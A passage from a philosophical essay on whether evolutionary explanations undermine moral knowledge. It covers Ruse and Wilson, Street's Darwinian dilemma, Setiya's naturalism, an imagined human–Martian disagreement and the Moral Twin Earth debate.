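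### Ruse and Wilson's aliens

The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson think that evolution changes the principles themselves. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), they attribute human moral thinking to "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in the development of the mind that favour some choices over others. One of their best examples is a study in which native speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart, and the words clustered around blue, green, yellow and red. Researchers also taught invented colour words to two groups of Dani volunteers in New Guinea, whose own language had very few. The group whose words matched the four clusters learned about twice as quickly.

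Ruse and Wilson's moral example is incest between brothers and sisters. Children who live in very close contact during roughly their first six years do not later form strong sexual bonds with each other. This holds even for unrelated children, such as those raised together in Israeli kibbutzim. Ruse and Wilson think natural selection produced this inhibition because inbreeding harms offspring, and that societies then reinforced it with taboos. So people can feel strongly that incest is wrong without knowing why the feeling evolved.

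Ruse and Wilson infer that ethical premises probably differ from one intelligent species to another, since each species has its own genetic history. They can easily imagine aliens who regard cannibalism, incest, parricide and eating one another's faeces as highly moral. Humans descended from a different stock might have felt just as certain that these practices were moral. Among humans, they expect moral codes to converge, because people largely share the same inherited biases. Like Thompson, they therefore draw the boundary at the species, but on biological grounds that he would reject.

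The alien customs they list would reflect different circumstances rather than different moral standards. Termites pass useful microbes to one another by eating faeces, and a human moralist could accept this practice among intelligent termites. If inbreeding did no harm in some species, one of the main objections to incest would lapse. Even cannibals might eat only those who had died naturally and had wished to be eaten. A clear difference of standards would require aliens who kill and eat neighbours who want to live, without needing to, and who reason well in doing so. Evolution might produce aliens who feel no objection to this, but that would not settle whether their reasoning was sound.

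### From the cause of a belief to its truth

Cobbe, Ruse and Wilson argue in much the same way that if evolution could have given people a different conscience, there is no right or wrong independent of the conscience people have. Cobbe was horrified by this conclusion, while Ruse and Wilson welcome it. The argument needs a further premise. If astronomy had developed differently, people today might believe that the sun goes round the earth, and they would be wrong. Darwin's bees would show that moral beliefs depend on how a species evolved, but the bees might still be mistaken about their brothers, or humans might be mistaken about theirs.

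Ruse and Wilson add the premise that an objective morality would be redundant, because humans would still think about right and wrong as they do even if it did not exist. They also ask why anyone should assume that evolution has put humans in touch with ultimate moral truths. If there are such truths, they write, "perhaps cannibalism is obligatory".

Epoché Magazine's *Can Evolution Debunk Our Moral Beliefs* calls this reasoning confused and unclear, and the reasoning does conflate two conclusions. A barometer needle stuck at "rain" points there whatever the weather, so its position is no evidence that it will rain or that it will stay dry. Similarly, the redundancy argument might take away people's grounds for their moral beliefs without showing that the beliefs are false. It gives even less support to the idea that each species has an ethics that is correct for it. The remark about cannibalism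 suggests the opposite, since it involves an imagined moral truth that humans have missed.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street tries to close this gap in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argues against realists, who believe that some evaluative claims are true independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. For example, most people think they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and creatures with this tendency leave more descendants than creatures with the opposite one. Beings that had evolved more like lions, bonobos or social insects would presumably have started from very different values. Street asks realists how natural selection's influence on our values is related to the independent truth about value.

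Suppose the realist says that selection shaped human values in ways unrelated to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat could arrive, but it would be an astonishing coincidence. As a crude illustration, suppose that there are ten separate moral questions with two possible answers each, and that selection fixes people's answers independently of the truth. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of getting at least eight right is about 1 in 18. The realist who takes this view has to accept either such a coincidence or the likelihood that most human values are badly mistaken.

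The realist can say instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who could recognize evaluative truths were more likely to survive and reproduce. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who feel they have a reason to feed their children end up with more surviving children, whether or not that feeling matches an independent truth. Adding the truth complicates the explanation, and it is unclear how recognizing that truth would have helped anyone survive. By contrast, any explanation of why it helps to see cliffs has to mention cliffs.

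Street concludes that realism is false and that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. Roughly, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true for her if it would withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of her other evaluative judgements. Evolved judgements can then be true without coincidence, because selection shaped the attitudes on which their truth depends. But if a worker bee's judgement that she should kill her brothers withstood scrutiny from the standpoint of everything else she valued, she would have a reason to kill them.

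This is relativity of standards, but the standards are relative to a person's attitudes rather than her species. A human with all the attitudes of a worker bee would have a worker bee's reasons. Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) accepts a similar result about an imagined Caligula who wants above all to torture people and whose values are perfectly coherent. Thompson would say that both humans reason badly.

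Thompson also has an answer to the dilemma that someone who believes in moral truths independent of every species cannot give. He holds that treating justice as a reason is part of what sets the human standard. If he is right, evolution shaped the standard and the judgements together, so their agreement is no coincidence. Korsgaard's theory, if it succeeded, would also escape the dilemma, because it derives the norms from agency itself.

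Realists have tried to explain why our values match moral truths without assuming that anyone detects those truths. In "The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism" (2010), Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, so their values will tend to be roughly right. Street objects that such replies assume an evaluative claim of the kind whose reliability is in doubt. The bees raise a more specific problem. Killing the drones presumably helps the colony survive, so Enoch's explanation seems to support the bees' conscience as well as ours. He could say that both are right in their own circumstances, but then he needs some other explanation of how humans know that individuals have claims against the group.

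### Can reasoning correct what evolution supplied?

Sidgwick's remark about the superior bee implies the reply that reasoning can improve on instinct. Darwin describes this happening among humans. When small tribes unite into larger communities, he writes, "the simplest reason" would show each person that he should extend his sympathies to everyone in the nation, including people he has never met. Only an artificial barrier then stops him from extending them to all nations, and Darwin thinks they finally reach all sentient beings.

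In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that reason explains better than natural selection why people accept Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, which gives equal weight to the good of every individual. Natural selection would favour concern for relatives and useful partners, they argue, and it is hard to see how concern for everyone would have helped anyone to leave more descendants. If they are right, a bee that could reason might also discover the principle, and would then have to count the good of its brothers.

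Street replies that people can assess their values only by relying on other values, so if selection has distorted all of them, the assessment will be distorted too. Suppose the worker bee asks whether the drones really have to die. If she already gives some weight to their suffering, she may look for a gentler method, such as raising fewer drones next year. Otherwise she has no reason to regard a gentler method as an improvement. Nor does consistency require her to treat drones like workers, since she thinks there is a relevant difference between them.

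However, people also have to use memory to check memory, and logic to check logic. Cobbe said in 1871 that people should go on trusting their moral consciousness as they trust their other faculties. Street can reply that sight deserves more trust than conscience, because the evolutionary explanation of sight refers to the things people see. Her answer is less clear for advanced mathematics, which human ancestors had no use for. A realist may ask why, if a general ability to reason can lead people to mathematical truths, it could not also lead them to moral ones. The evolutionary origin of reason is therefore not enough to rule out that reason can reach moral truths, though this argument does not show that it can.

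### Would other social species arrive at similar rules?

Different evolutionary histories may produce fewer distinct moralities than Darwin's example suggests. Ruse and Wilson say there is no evidence that any set of moral premises would be best for every civilized species on every planet, and a great deal of evidence against it. By contrast, Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees with Darwin that human morality comes from an evolved capacity but argues that a radically different alien moral system is impossible.

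One reason to expect similar rules is that cooperation poses the same problem for very different creatures. Suppose that two Martians meet repeatedly, and that each time each decides whether to help the other with its roof. Helping costs the helper *c* and gives the other a larger benefit *b*, and after each meeting there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. The neighbour helps at first and afterwards does whatever its partner did last time. A Martian that always helps this neighbour can expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). If it never helps, it gets *b* once and then nothing. Helping is therefore at least as good when

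*w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If helping takes one day's work and saves the neighbour four, a one-in-four chance of another meeting is enough to make it worthwhile. The neighbour's strategy is called tit for tat, and it won the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The calculation does not depend on anything specific to humans. Ruse and Wilson suggest that human ideas of fairness look much like what evolution would produce through such exchanges.

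Darwin gives many examples of cooperation in other animals, such as wolves hunting together, pelicans fishing together, and monkeys picking thorns out of one another's fur. He says no human tribe could hold together if murder, robbery and treachery were common within it. But early societies, he says, did not regard these acts as crimes when the victims belonged to another tribe. The calculation likewise gives a Martian no reason to help someone it will never meet again, or someone who can neither return the help nor retaliate. Drones that the colony no longer needs can do neither. So the pressure to cooperate could lead many species to similar rules about their partners without leading them to care about everyone.

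Not all social animals converge on exchange between equals. The University of Edinburgh's *Meeting Aliens* describes a lecture in which the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris predicts that alien life will almost certainly include eusociality, the social organization of beehives. Most members of a eusocial group raise the young of others and do not breed. Eusociality has evolved many times in insects and also in mammals, so convergence might make hives common in the universe.

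Perhaps a hive could never produce beings with a conscience. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* reports a reply to Street by the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, who connects the human ability to perceive moral truth with our unusually long childhood. He points out that lions and bonobos lack the nuclear family and suggests that a moralizing species may need a particular evolutionary path. If so, Darwin's bees are impossible. But humans are the only example of such a species, so it is hard to tell whether a long childhood and lasting pairs helped morality develop or just happened to accompany it.

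The evidence for moral convergence has a similar weakness. The values that human cultures share are little evidence of what a separate evolution would produce, since all humans have the same evolutionary origin. Wolves, pelicans and bees evolved cooperation separately, but as far as anyone knows they have no moral beliefs to compare. The evidence supports some convergence in behaviour, but it is a conjecture that moral principles would converge too.

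Even if explorers found ten separately evolved species that all condemned cheating, Street could explain their agreement by the problem of cooperation they had all faced. A realist would have to show that they had also responded to a moral truth. Finding no species like Darwin's bees would also leave open what such bees ought to do. Kant's law would apply to a possible hive as much as to a real one, and Thompson could still say that the possible hive's members would have their own standard.

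## Two species that each trust their own moral sense

Suppose a ferry sinks and a swimmer can reach only one of two people, her brother or a stranger. Nearly all humans think she may choose her brother, but nearly all Martians think she must give the two an equal chance, perhaps by picking at random. Martians think this because for most of their history they raised their young in common nurseries, where nobody could tell whose child was whose, and anyone who played favourites lost the help of the others. Martians now live in families and love their brothers as humans do, so the swimmer's situation is the same on both planets. But they still have the old conviction, and it survives reflection as well as the human one does.

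Even if humans happen to be right that the swimmer may choose her brother, they may not *know* it. Philosophers usually think that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief but doesn't know the time. Humans seem to have been lucky in much the same way, since they trusted the moral sense that evolution gave them, just as the Martians did.

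One could say that one species is right by luck, that neither has ethical knowledge, that each is right about its own ethics, or that one has a better explanation of why its moral sense is reliable. In *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), the philosopher Kieran Setiya tries to show how ethical knowledge could be more than luck, and his answer depends on human nature.

### Who has the evidence?

Setiya begins with justification, which is less demanding than knowledge. According to the "equal weight view", two people who are equally intelligent and well informed should both suspend judgement when they disagree, so neither species would be justified in its belief about the swimmer. Setiya rejects this view, as Machuca (2014) explains in a review of *Knowing Right from Wrong*. Setiya thinks the evidence for an ethical belief ultimately consists of non-ethical facts, such as that the man in the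 water is her brother and that she can reach only one person. If facts like these necessarily make her choice permissible, they support the human belief and count against the Martian one, even though both species accept all of them.

Setiya also thinks that coherence cannot justify either side's beliefs. The two sets of beliefs may be equally coherent, so humans could prefer theirs only by assuming, without evidence, that they are the more reliable judges. He calls this epistemic egoism. Kurth (2013), in another review of the book, is less sure that it is objectionable, and notes that some philosophers consider this kind of deference to oneself essential to judging what to do.

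Machuca objects that Setiya begs the question, because the two sides disagree precisely about which belief the evidence supports. But Setiya does not claim that his evidence would persuade an opponent. In an interview with Marshall, *What Anscombe Intended*, he says he cannot show such people that they are mistaken except by standards they won't accept. His position is consistent, though the Martians could say the same about humans.

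Humans might add that they have many true moral beliefs, so their moral sense must be reliable. Street compares this argument to claiming to have won the lottery just because one has a ticket. Setiya replies that the moral beliefs are only an intermediate step, because they rest on non-ethical evidence. Kurth thinks this does not adequately address Street's worry, since one also needs a justification for moving from the non-ethical facts to the ethical verdict. In the ferry case, humans and Martians disagree only about that move.

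### True by accident

Even a justified belief can be true by accident. Street's dilemma suggests that evolution explains our moral beliefs without any reference to moral truths. Setiya argues that, if so, those beliefs are not knowledge, even if they are true and come from a reliable moral sense.

A reliable method is not enough for knowledge. Suppose a shop sells two sealed almanacs, one right about every tide next year and one wrong about every tide. Ana knows nothing about either, picks one by tossing a coin and believes whatever it says. If she gets the good one, her method is perfectly reliable, but it is an accident that she uses a reliable method. Setiya holds that knowing something requires using a reliable method *because* it is reliable. Humans do not seem to meet this requirement in the ferry case, since they would have trusted the Martian moral sense just as readily if they had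 evolved with it.

The Martians pose a problem even if they are only imagined, because the same kind of explanation, one that doesn't involve moral truth, accounts for their belief and for ours. By contrast, imagined creatures that see cliffs where there are none don't threaten our knowledge of cliffs, because real cliffs help to explain why we see cliffs.

God could solve the problem by deliberately giving humans a reliable moral sense. Without God, Setiya thinks, the connection between moral facts and moral beliefs must be constitutive, meaning that the two tend to match because of what moral facts are, or because of what it is to have beliefs about them. He argues that there must be such a connection because he knows, for example, that torture is wrong. Machuca says that this has no force against a sceptic, who denies that Setiya knows it. Another difficulty is that a Martian who was sure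 that the swimmer must be impartial could argue in the same way for a connection between the moral facts and *Martian* beliefs.

### Individuals, communities and human nature

Two kinds of theory offer a constitutive connection between moral judgements and moral facts. Constructivists hold that people's judgements make the facts what they are. Externalists, as Setiya calls them, hold that the facts are prior to the judgements, but that anyone who has a moral concept must be disposed to apply it more or less correctly.

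The simpler versions of both views make error too difficult. If the swimmer's own judgement determined what she may do, she couldn't be wrong about it. Communities can be wrong too. Suppose that everyone on an island has believed for generations that slavery is just. A constructivist who thinks a community's judgement determines what is just must say that slavery *is* just there. An externalist who thinks a community has the concept of justice only if its beliefs about justice are mostly true must say that the islanders are mostly right about justice or lack the concept. Communities that shared the concept would then have to agree far more than they actually do. Machuca reports that Setiya rejects such theories because they lead either to relativism or to this implausible amount of agreement.

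Setiya therefore ties the ethical facts to human nature. He claims that human beings by nature believe the truth about ethics when they are well informed about the non-ethical facts. This claim is a natural-historical judgement, so it can be true even if most humans have false moral beliefs, just as it is true that the egg of the umbrella jelly grows into a polyp although almost every egg dies first. The islanders can be wrong because adverse conditions have kept them from developing as humans naturally do.

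The egg example also suggests how a claim about a whole species could explain what one person knows. An egg that becomes a polyp was lucky that nothing ate it, but it didn't become a polyp rather than a barnacle by accident. A woman who grew up far from the island may likewise have been lucky in her upbringing, but if Setiya is right, it is no accident that she believes, correctly, that slavery is unjust.

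Adverse conditions are harder to identify. The islanders may think that an upbringing without slaves distorts people's judgement. If Setiya counts the island as an adverse environment only because people there believe something false, no amount of moral error could count against his claim about human nature. With the jelly, an expert can explain what helps and harms an egg without first deciding what it ought to become, at least insofar as growth and reproduction provide a standard. Setiya needs a comparable way to explain what helps and harms moral development. Machuca notes that Setiya finds little empirical evidence on either side, and that he ends the book by expressing "hope" and "faith" that humans are by nature reliable in ethics.

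### What this implies about the Martians

Adverse conditions cannot explain the disagreement about the swimmer, because humans and Martians have both developed as their kinds naturally do. If there is a single truth about what she may do and humans have found it, then human nature leads towards the truth and Martian nature leads away from it. That again looks like luck, this time on the part of the whole species.

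If the human moral sense is right, that may still be luck, even if no human could have had a Martian one, since a creature with a different nature would not be human. Similarly, an almanac with different predictions would be a different almanac, but it may still be luck that Ana has the one that is right.

The luck disappears only if human nature helps determine either what is right or what humans are thinking about when they think about right and wrong. Setiya considers two ways it might do so. According to natural constructivism, roughly, what is right is right because humans by nature believe it is. If so, there seems to be no reason why Martian nature would not determine what is right for Martians. Each species would then know its own ethics, so the view leads to relativity of standards.

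Setiya prefers natural externalism, which holds that the ethical facts are prior to anyone's beliefs, but that humans by nature have moral concepts that they apply reliably. This view leads to much the same choice, though it sounds less relativistic. If Martians by nature apply their moral concepts reliably too, the two species cannot be contradicting each other about the swimmer, at least if both are reliable on that question. If only humans are reliable, Setiya needs to explain why human nature has this advantage.

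His interview with Marshall, from before the book came out, shows which way he leaned. He says that the book's "secret doctrine" is that people can know *absolute* ethical facts only if God explains their knowledge. Since he does not believe in God, he had become more open to the idea that ethical facts are "objective without being absolute", meaning that they do not depend on particular societies but do depend partly on us. If "us" means human beings, this is very close to saying that each species is right about its own ethics. He found the conclusion uncomfortable and was not at all sure of it, and he had also become less confident in rejecting social relativism.

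The ferry case is awkward even for someone who believes in God. Unless each species has its own ethics, a God who gave humans a reliable moral sense must have given Martians a misleading one or let theirs go wrong.

That last option also has a drawback. The Martians believe that *everyone* should be impartial, including human swimmers. If a human swimmer is in fact permitted to choose her brother and a Martian is not, then each species is wrong about the other, and its moral sense is reliable only about its own members. Thompson could avoid this by saying that when anyone thinks about what "one" may do, they are thinking only about their own kind. But this claim about what the two species mean needs its own support, since both would say that they disagree.

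### Human nature with a history

Setiya returned to human nature in "Human Nature, History, and the Limits of Critique" (2024). According to the abstract on his PhilPeople page, he still thinks human nature explains ethical knowledge, but he understands human nature as the natural history of the species rather than its essence, and he holds that society and history help to determine that natural history. In *Changing Our Nature*, Congdon likewise argues that Foot's kind of naturalism can combine strong objectivity with a thoroughly historical view of value.

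Setiya denies that his argument leads to social relativism, though if history shapes human nature, two human populations with separate histories might seem to be in the same position as humans and Martians. His reason is presumably that the relevant natural history belongs to humanity as a whole, so a single society, like the island of slave owners, can depart from it.

He accepts that his view limits how far people can criticize their own society. As a society becomes "total", he thinks, critique can only be immanent, meaning that critics must rely on standards the society already contains. He says that Theodor Adorno and the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, were right to this extent. If the slave-owning island absorbed every other society, a critic could still point out that the islanders praised freedom and kept slaves. But if they had never valued freedom, equality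 or anything else that counted against slavery, she would have no standard to appeal to. A Martian who wondered whether Martian impartiality was a mistake might have a similar problem.

### What human nature would have to track

Setiya suggests that if human nature does lead people to the truth, it may do so by leading them to keep track of the natural facts on which moral truths depend. Kurth objects that Setiya's general account of moral knowledge, and the optimistic view of human nature behind it, leave too much unexplained.

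In the ferry case, humans and Martians are equally good at tracking the natural facts. They both notice who is drowning, how far away he is and whose brother he is, yet they reach opposite verdicts. So human nature would also have to dispose people to draw the right conclusions from these facts, and the ability to notice them does not explain that disposition.

Setiya also suggests that human emotions could help explain the connection between moral concepts and what they stand for. Love for a brother might help someone see that he has a special claim on her. But the Martians love their brothers too, and perhaps they also feel horror at favouritism. Kurth asks why anyone should think emotions are reliable enough for this, and whether relying on them is compatible with the robust objectivity Setiya wants to defend. He also worries more generally that Setiya has no familiar kind of knowledge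 to use as a model, because he distinguishes moral knowledge from science, mathematics and perception.

Setiya's view rules out giving up on knowledge here and settling for justified belief. As Machuca explains, Setiya thinks that a justified belief is an exercise, perhaps an imperfect one, of a capacity to know. If humans had no capacity for ethical knowledge, they would have no justified ethical beliefs either.

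### A third fact behind belief and truth

Some realists accept that moral facts and moral beliefs do not explain each other but think that something else explains why they match. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Enoch on Epistemological Challenge* (2010) describes these realists as believing that moral truths are independent of our judgements and causally inert. Two clocks in different rooms can show the same time, although neither affects the other, because the same person set both. Enoch calls his evolutionary explanation a pre-established harmony of this kind, with the goodness of survival in the role of the person who set the clocks.

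As with the hive bees, this explains the Martians' reliability just as well as ours. Favouring relatives helped human ancestors survive, and impartiality helped Martian ancestors survive in their nurseries. So the goodness of survival gives us no reason to think that we are right about the swimmer and the Martians are wrong.

Enoch could reply that he only needs to explain why moral beliefs are true in general. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and the two species disagree about 20 of them. On each of those 20, exactly one species is wrong, so they make 20 mistakes between them. If they are right about everything else, they average 90 correct answers out of 100, which is still quite reliable. If they disagreed about all 100, the average would fall to 50. But if all a human knows is that the ferry question is among the disputed 20, an explanation that applies equally to both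 species gives her no more than an even chance of being right about it. She may know that the swimmer ought to save someone, which both species believe, without knowing whether the swimmer may choose to save her own brother.

The philosopher Erik Wielenberg uses a different third fact in "On the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality" (2010). He suggests that certain cognitive abilities give a being moral rights and also enable it to believe that it has them. Anyone able to think "I have rights" would therefore be correct. This applies equally to humans and Martians, and it might explain how both could know that nobody may push the stranger under the water. It doesn't settle whether the stranger has a right to an equal chance of rescue. If the Martians' abilities give them that right, and humans have the same abilities, then a human stranger has it too and the usual human belief is mistaken.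 Wielenberg would need a further argument to establish which rights these abilities give.

Street objects that such replies assume an evaluative claim. That objection applies to both explanations, and Martians could easily find a premise that suited them better. They might say that impartial concern is good and that life in the nurseries led them to value it, so their belief about the swimmer is no coincidence. Humans could say the same about family love. Each species would have an explanation that vindicated its own moral sense, but neither would persuade the other.

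Philosophers disagree about whether replies of this form are legitimate. Andrew Moon argued in 2016 that they are valid under certain conditions. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanation* responds that moral realists do not meet those conditions. It adds that Moon's reply works only on an externalist view of defeaters, which are considerations that take away a belief's justification. Roughly, on such a view, whether learning about evolution undermines a belief can depend on facts the believer is unaware of. One species might then lose its justification while the other kept it, and neither could tell which had lost it.

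### An explanation that only one species has

One species has a better claim to knowledge only if the explanation of its belief includes something that the explanation of the other's lacks. Confidence, coherence and past usefulness can't provide this difference, because humans and Martians both have all three.

Whether people reached a moral view by reasoning might affect how much their agreement counts as evidence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think reason explains why some humans accept universal benevolence despite their natural concern for relatives. Suppose many humans reason their way to the view that the swimmer must be impartial, while hardly any Martians reason their way out of it. The human converts would be better evidence for impartiality than the Martians who had always believed in it, since natural selection is a less obvious explanation of the converts' belief. If instead Martians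 who had thought carefully about family life concluded that the swimmer may choose her brother, that would be evidence for the usual human view.

Street's reply that reasoning relies on other evolved values still applies. If both species already valued fairness for evolutionary reasons, for example, that could explain their agreement. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had begun with very different values and could each follow the argument that changed the other's mind. It would still not prove that their shared belief was true, but a human who held that belief would no longer trust it only because she was born human.

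## Moral Twin Earth, pebble sorters and the change of subject

Humans and Martians would both say they disagree about the swimmer, but if relativity of subject matter is true, they are wrong. Philosophers have tested this idea by adapting an example originally about water.

### Two liquids called "water"

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition from H₂O, which he abbreviates as XYZ. The inhabitants drink it, wash in it and call it "water". If someone on Earth says "Water is H₂O" and someone on Twin Earth replies "Water is not H₂O", both are right, because each is talking about the liquid on their own planet. Putnam thinks the two words already stood for different liquids in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. So what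 a word stands for can depend on what its users have been dealing with, and not only on what they believe about it.

Richard Boyd extended this idea to ethics in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). Roughly, he holds that a word refers to a property if causal connections between the property and people's use of the word tend, over time, to make what they say with it approximately true of the property. The property then "regulates" their use of the word. Boyd suggests that a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, regulates "good". People notice what makes their lives go better or worse, correct one another and pass on what they learn, so their use of "good" gradually comes to fit the cluster.

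This theory gave naturalists an answer to another of Moore's arguments. He had pointed out that, whatever natural property someone offers as a definition of "good", people can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. But people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. The theory also seemed to make room for deep moral disagreement. Two physicists with very different theories of the electron are both talking about electrons if electrons regulate how they both use the word. Similarly, two people with very different ideas of goodness could be talking about the same property if it regulates how they both use "good".

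### A promise on Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied to Boyd with a thought experiment about a planet called Moral Twin Earth, which they used again in *Troubles for new wave moral semantics* (1992). The planet's inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" much as humans do. They reason with these words about people's well-being, normally act on their judgements of what is right, and treat these judgements as especially important. But they are slightly more prone to guilt than humans and less prone to sympathy, and partly for this reason a different property regulates their use of "right". In the thought experiment, on Earth this property is having the best results, and on Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to certain duties.

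Suppose a woman has promised to mend a neighbour's roof before a storm. Two other families with equally bad roofs ask for her help, and she has time either to keep her promise or to mend both of theirs. A human says, "It would be right to break the promise," and a twin says, "It would not be right." If Boyd's theory is correct, the human has said that breaking the promise would have the best results, and the twin has said that it would not conform to the duties. Both statements are true, and they conflict no more than those of the two speakers in Putnam's example.

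Horgan and Timmons think this verdict is plainly wrong. Once the human and the twin in Putnam's example learned chemistry, they would stop arguing about water. But if the human and the moral twin learned which properties regulate their moral words, they would go on arguing about the promise, because the woman would still have to decide what to do. They conclude that moral words do not get their reference in the way Boyd describes.

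*From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) gives a version in which Martians and humans would end up with different moral theories even if both species reflected perfectly. If the two species met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and debate moral questions. Horgan and Timmons call a theory that denies they could have such a debate "chauvinistic", because it builds human moral standards into the meaning of moral words.

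Boyd's theory also has an odd consequence for moral knowledge. If it were true, a social scientist could in principle discover that the woman should break her promise by finding out which property regulates people's use of the word "right", without considering any reasons for or against breaking it.

### What the argument counts against

The same argument threatens any view on which what moral words are about depends on the speaker's kind. Thompson claims that "human" works like "I", and he ends up with such a view when he adds that thoughts about what "one" has reason to do are about the thinker's own life form. His view can still allow a real dispute about this woman. She is human, so a twin who says that *she* must keep her promise can be talking about the human standard and be wrong about it. The difficulty is with general claims, such as whether one may break a promise to help more people.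 When the human says that one may and the twin says that one may not, they also seem to disagree, but on Thompson's view they do not.

Moral Twin Earth does not count against the view that only standards are relative to a form of life. If that view were true, the human and the twin would contradict each other about the woman, and one of them would be mistaken about what a human should do.

Naturalists might try to avoid chauvinism by building into the meaning of "right" only principles that every competent speaker accepts, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong, and that an act that is right for one agent is right for any similar agent in similar circumstances. Humans and twins both accept these principles, so they would share a meaning. But Horgan and Timmons reply that such principles fit many moral theories, including both theories in the example, so they don't determine what "right"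 refers to. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, therefore treats the case as a threat to naturalist moral realism in general, not just to Boyd's version.

The threat also arises within a single species. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam's account of a colleague, Robert Nozick, who thought government spending on welfare morally impermissible. Putnam and Nozick were both well informed and had thought carefully about their principles, and further reflection seems unlikely to have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they were talking past each other.

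### Can people disagree without meaning the same thing?

According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, two standard replies are to explain away the intuition that the two sides disagree and to develop a theory of moral language that avoids the problem.

One challenge to the intuition is that the example may be inconsistent. Elliott and Isserow (2024) point out in *Moral Kombat* that the twins' moral outlook has to be both very similar to ours and significantly different. If the twins called an action "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, and said that such actions promote fat loss and a longer life, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness. If their outlook were almost the same as ours, their word would probably refer to the same property as ours. Elliott and Isserow cite Levy (*Moore on Twin Earth*) among the critics who have noticed this tension. There may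 be a case between the two extremes, but intuitions about it will be less firm.

Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that such intuitions are not good evidence. Competent English speakers have some authority about what English words apply to because they have learned to use them. They have never learned the twins' language, so their feeling that a twin's "right" means the same as theirs has no such authority. This is a reasonable worry, though people who learn a foreign language do seem able to tell whether its speakers are disagreeing with them. In 2013 Jorn Sonderholm also tried to discredit the intuition, and Horgan and Timmons replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

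*A dose of reality for moral twin earth* (Wisdom 2021) questions the comparison with water. The argument assumes that competent speakers all take a natural-kind word to refer to one underlying substance, even in imagined situations. Wisdom says nobody had tested this assumption and presents evidence from English speakers. If many people would call XYZ a kind of water, the contrast between "water" and "right" is weaker than Horgan and Timmons need.

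Other philosophers accept that the two sides disagree but deny that this requires their words to refer to the same thing. The human and the twin may have conflicting attitudes, since one wants the woman to break her promise and the other wants her to keep it. Or they may disagree about how to use a word. Two astronomers could use "planet" differently, so that each says something true about Pluto, and still argue about whose use is better.

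Elliott and Isserow think that the two sides probably also have conflicting *beliefs*. Suppose a visitor defends torturing conscious beings for fun, but by "conscious" he turns out to mean "able to speak". He and his hosts have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree about whether it is permissible to torture conscious beings that can speak. Similarly, the human who says it is right to break the promise will also believe that the woman's weightiest reasons favour breaking it, and the twin will believe that they favour keeping it. Elliott and Isserow argue that people can have the concept of what one ought to do, all things considered, without any specifically moral concepts. If humans and twins share that concept, they can contradict each other about what the woman ought to do even if their moral words refer to different properties.

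This explains well why the argument would not feel like a mere confusion about words, but it assumes that "reason" and "ought" refer to the same things on both planets. The difference in temperament that gave "right" two meanings might also have given these words two meanings, in which case the human and the twin would not be contradicting each other about the woman's reasons either.

### Roles and natural targets

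Ralph Wedgwood first proposed a theory on which "ought" would have the same reference for both in "Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms" (2001). He starts from the way people use words in reasoning. Anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B", has a word that means *and*, whatever it sounds like and whatever their species. Wedgwood thinks the basic role of "ought" is to settle what to plan. Someone who judges that she ought to mend the two roofs is thereby committed to planning to mend them, and the word refers to whatever makes such a plan correct. The twins use their word in the same way, so it refers to the same thing.

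This explains well why the human and the twin seem to disagree. The explanation works only if something makes plans correct, and it leaves open whether the same plans are correct for every species. Thompson could accept that "ought" has this role everywhere and add that whether an agent's plan is correct depends on the agent's life form.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defend a different proposal in "Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem" (2016). They adapt David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural targets of reference than others. Suppose miners have often mistaken pyrite for gold. The property of being *either gold or pyrite* fits their use of "gold" better than the property of being gold does. But gold is a more natural target because it is a single element, so their word refers to gold and they have sometimes been wrong. In the same way,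 if one moral property is a much more natural target than the others, both the human "right" and the twin "right" could refer to it, although neither species applies the word perfectly. If that property is conformity to certain duties, humans are wrong about the promise.

It is hard to explain why any moral property should have this status, since rightness has no role in physics. A defender could say that a property can matter to ethics in the way that being a predator matters to ecology. But then the human and the twin may disagree about which property matters most to ethics. And if two properties were equally natural, the proposal would not determine which one either word referred to.

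### Eklund's question

The philosopher Matti Eklund asks in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) what would follow if these proposals failed. Suppose the twins have a word, "ought*", which guides their decisions exactly as "ought" guides ours but refers to something else. The woman ought to break her promise and ought* to keep it. She accepts both statements, since both are true, but she still has to choose. It is natural to wonder which concept to use in deciding.

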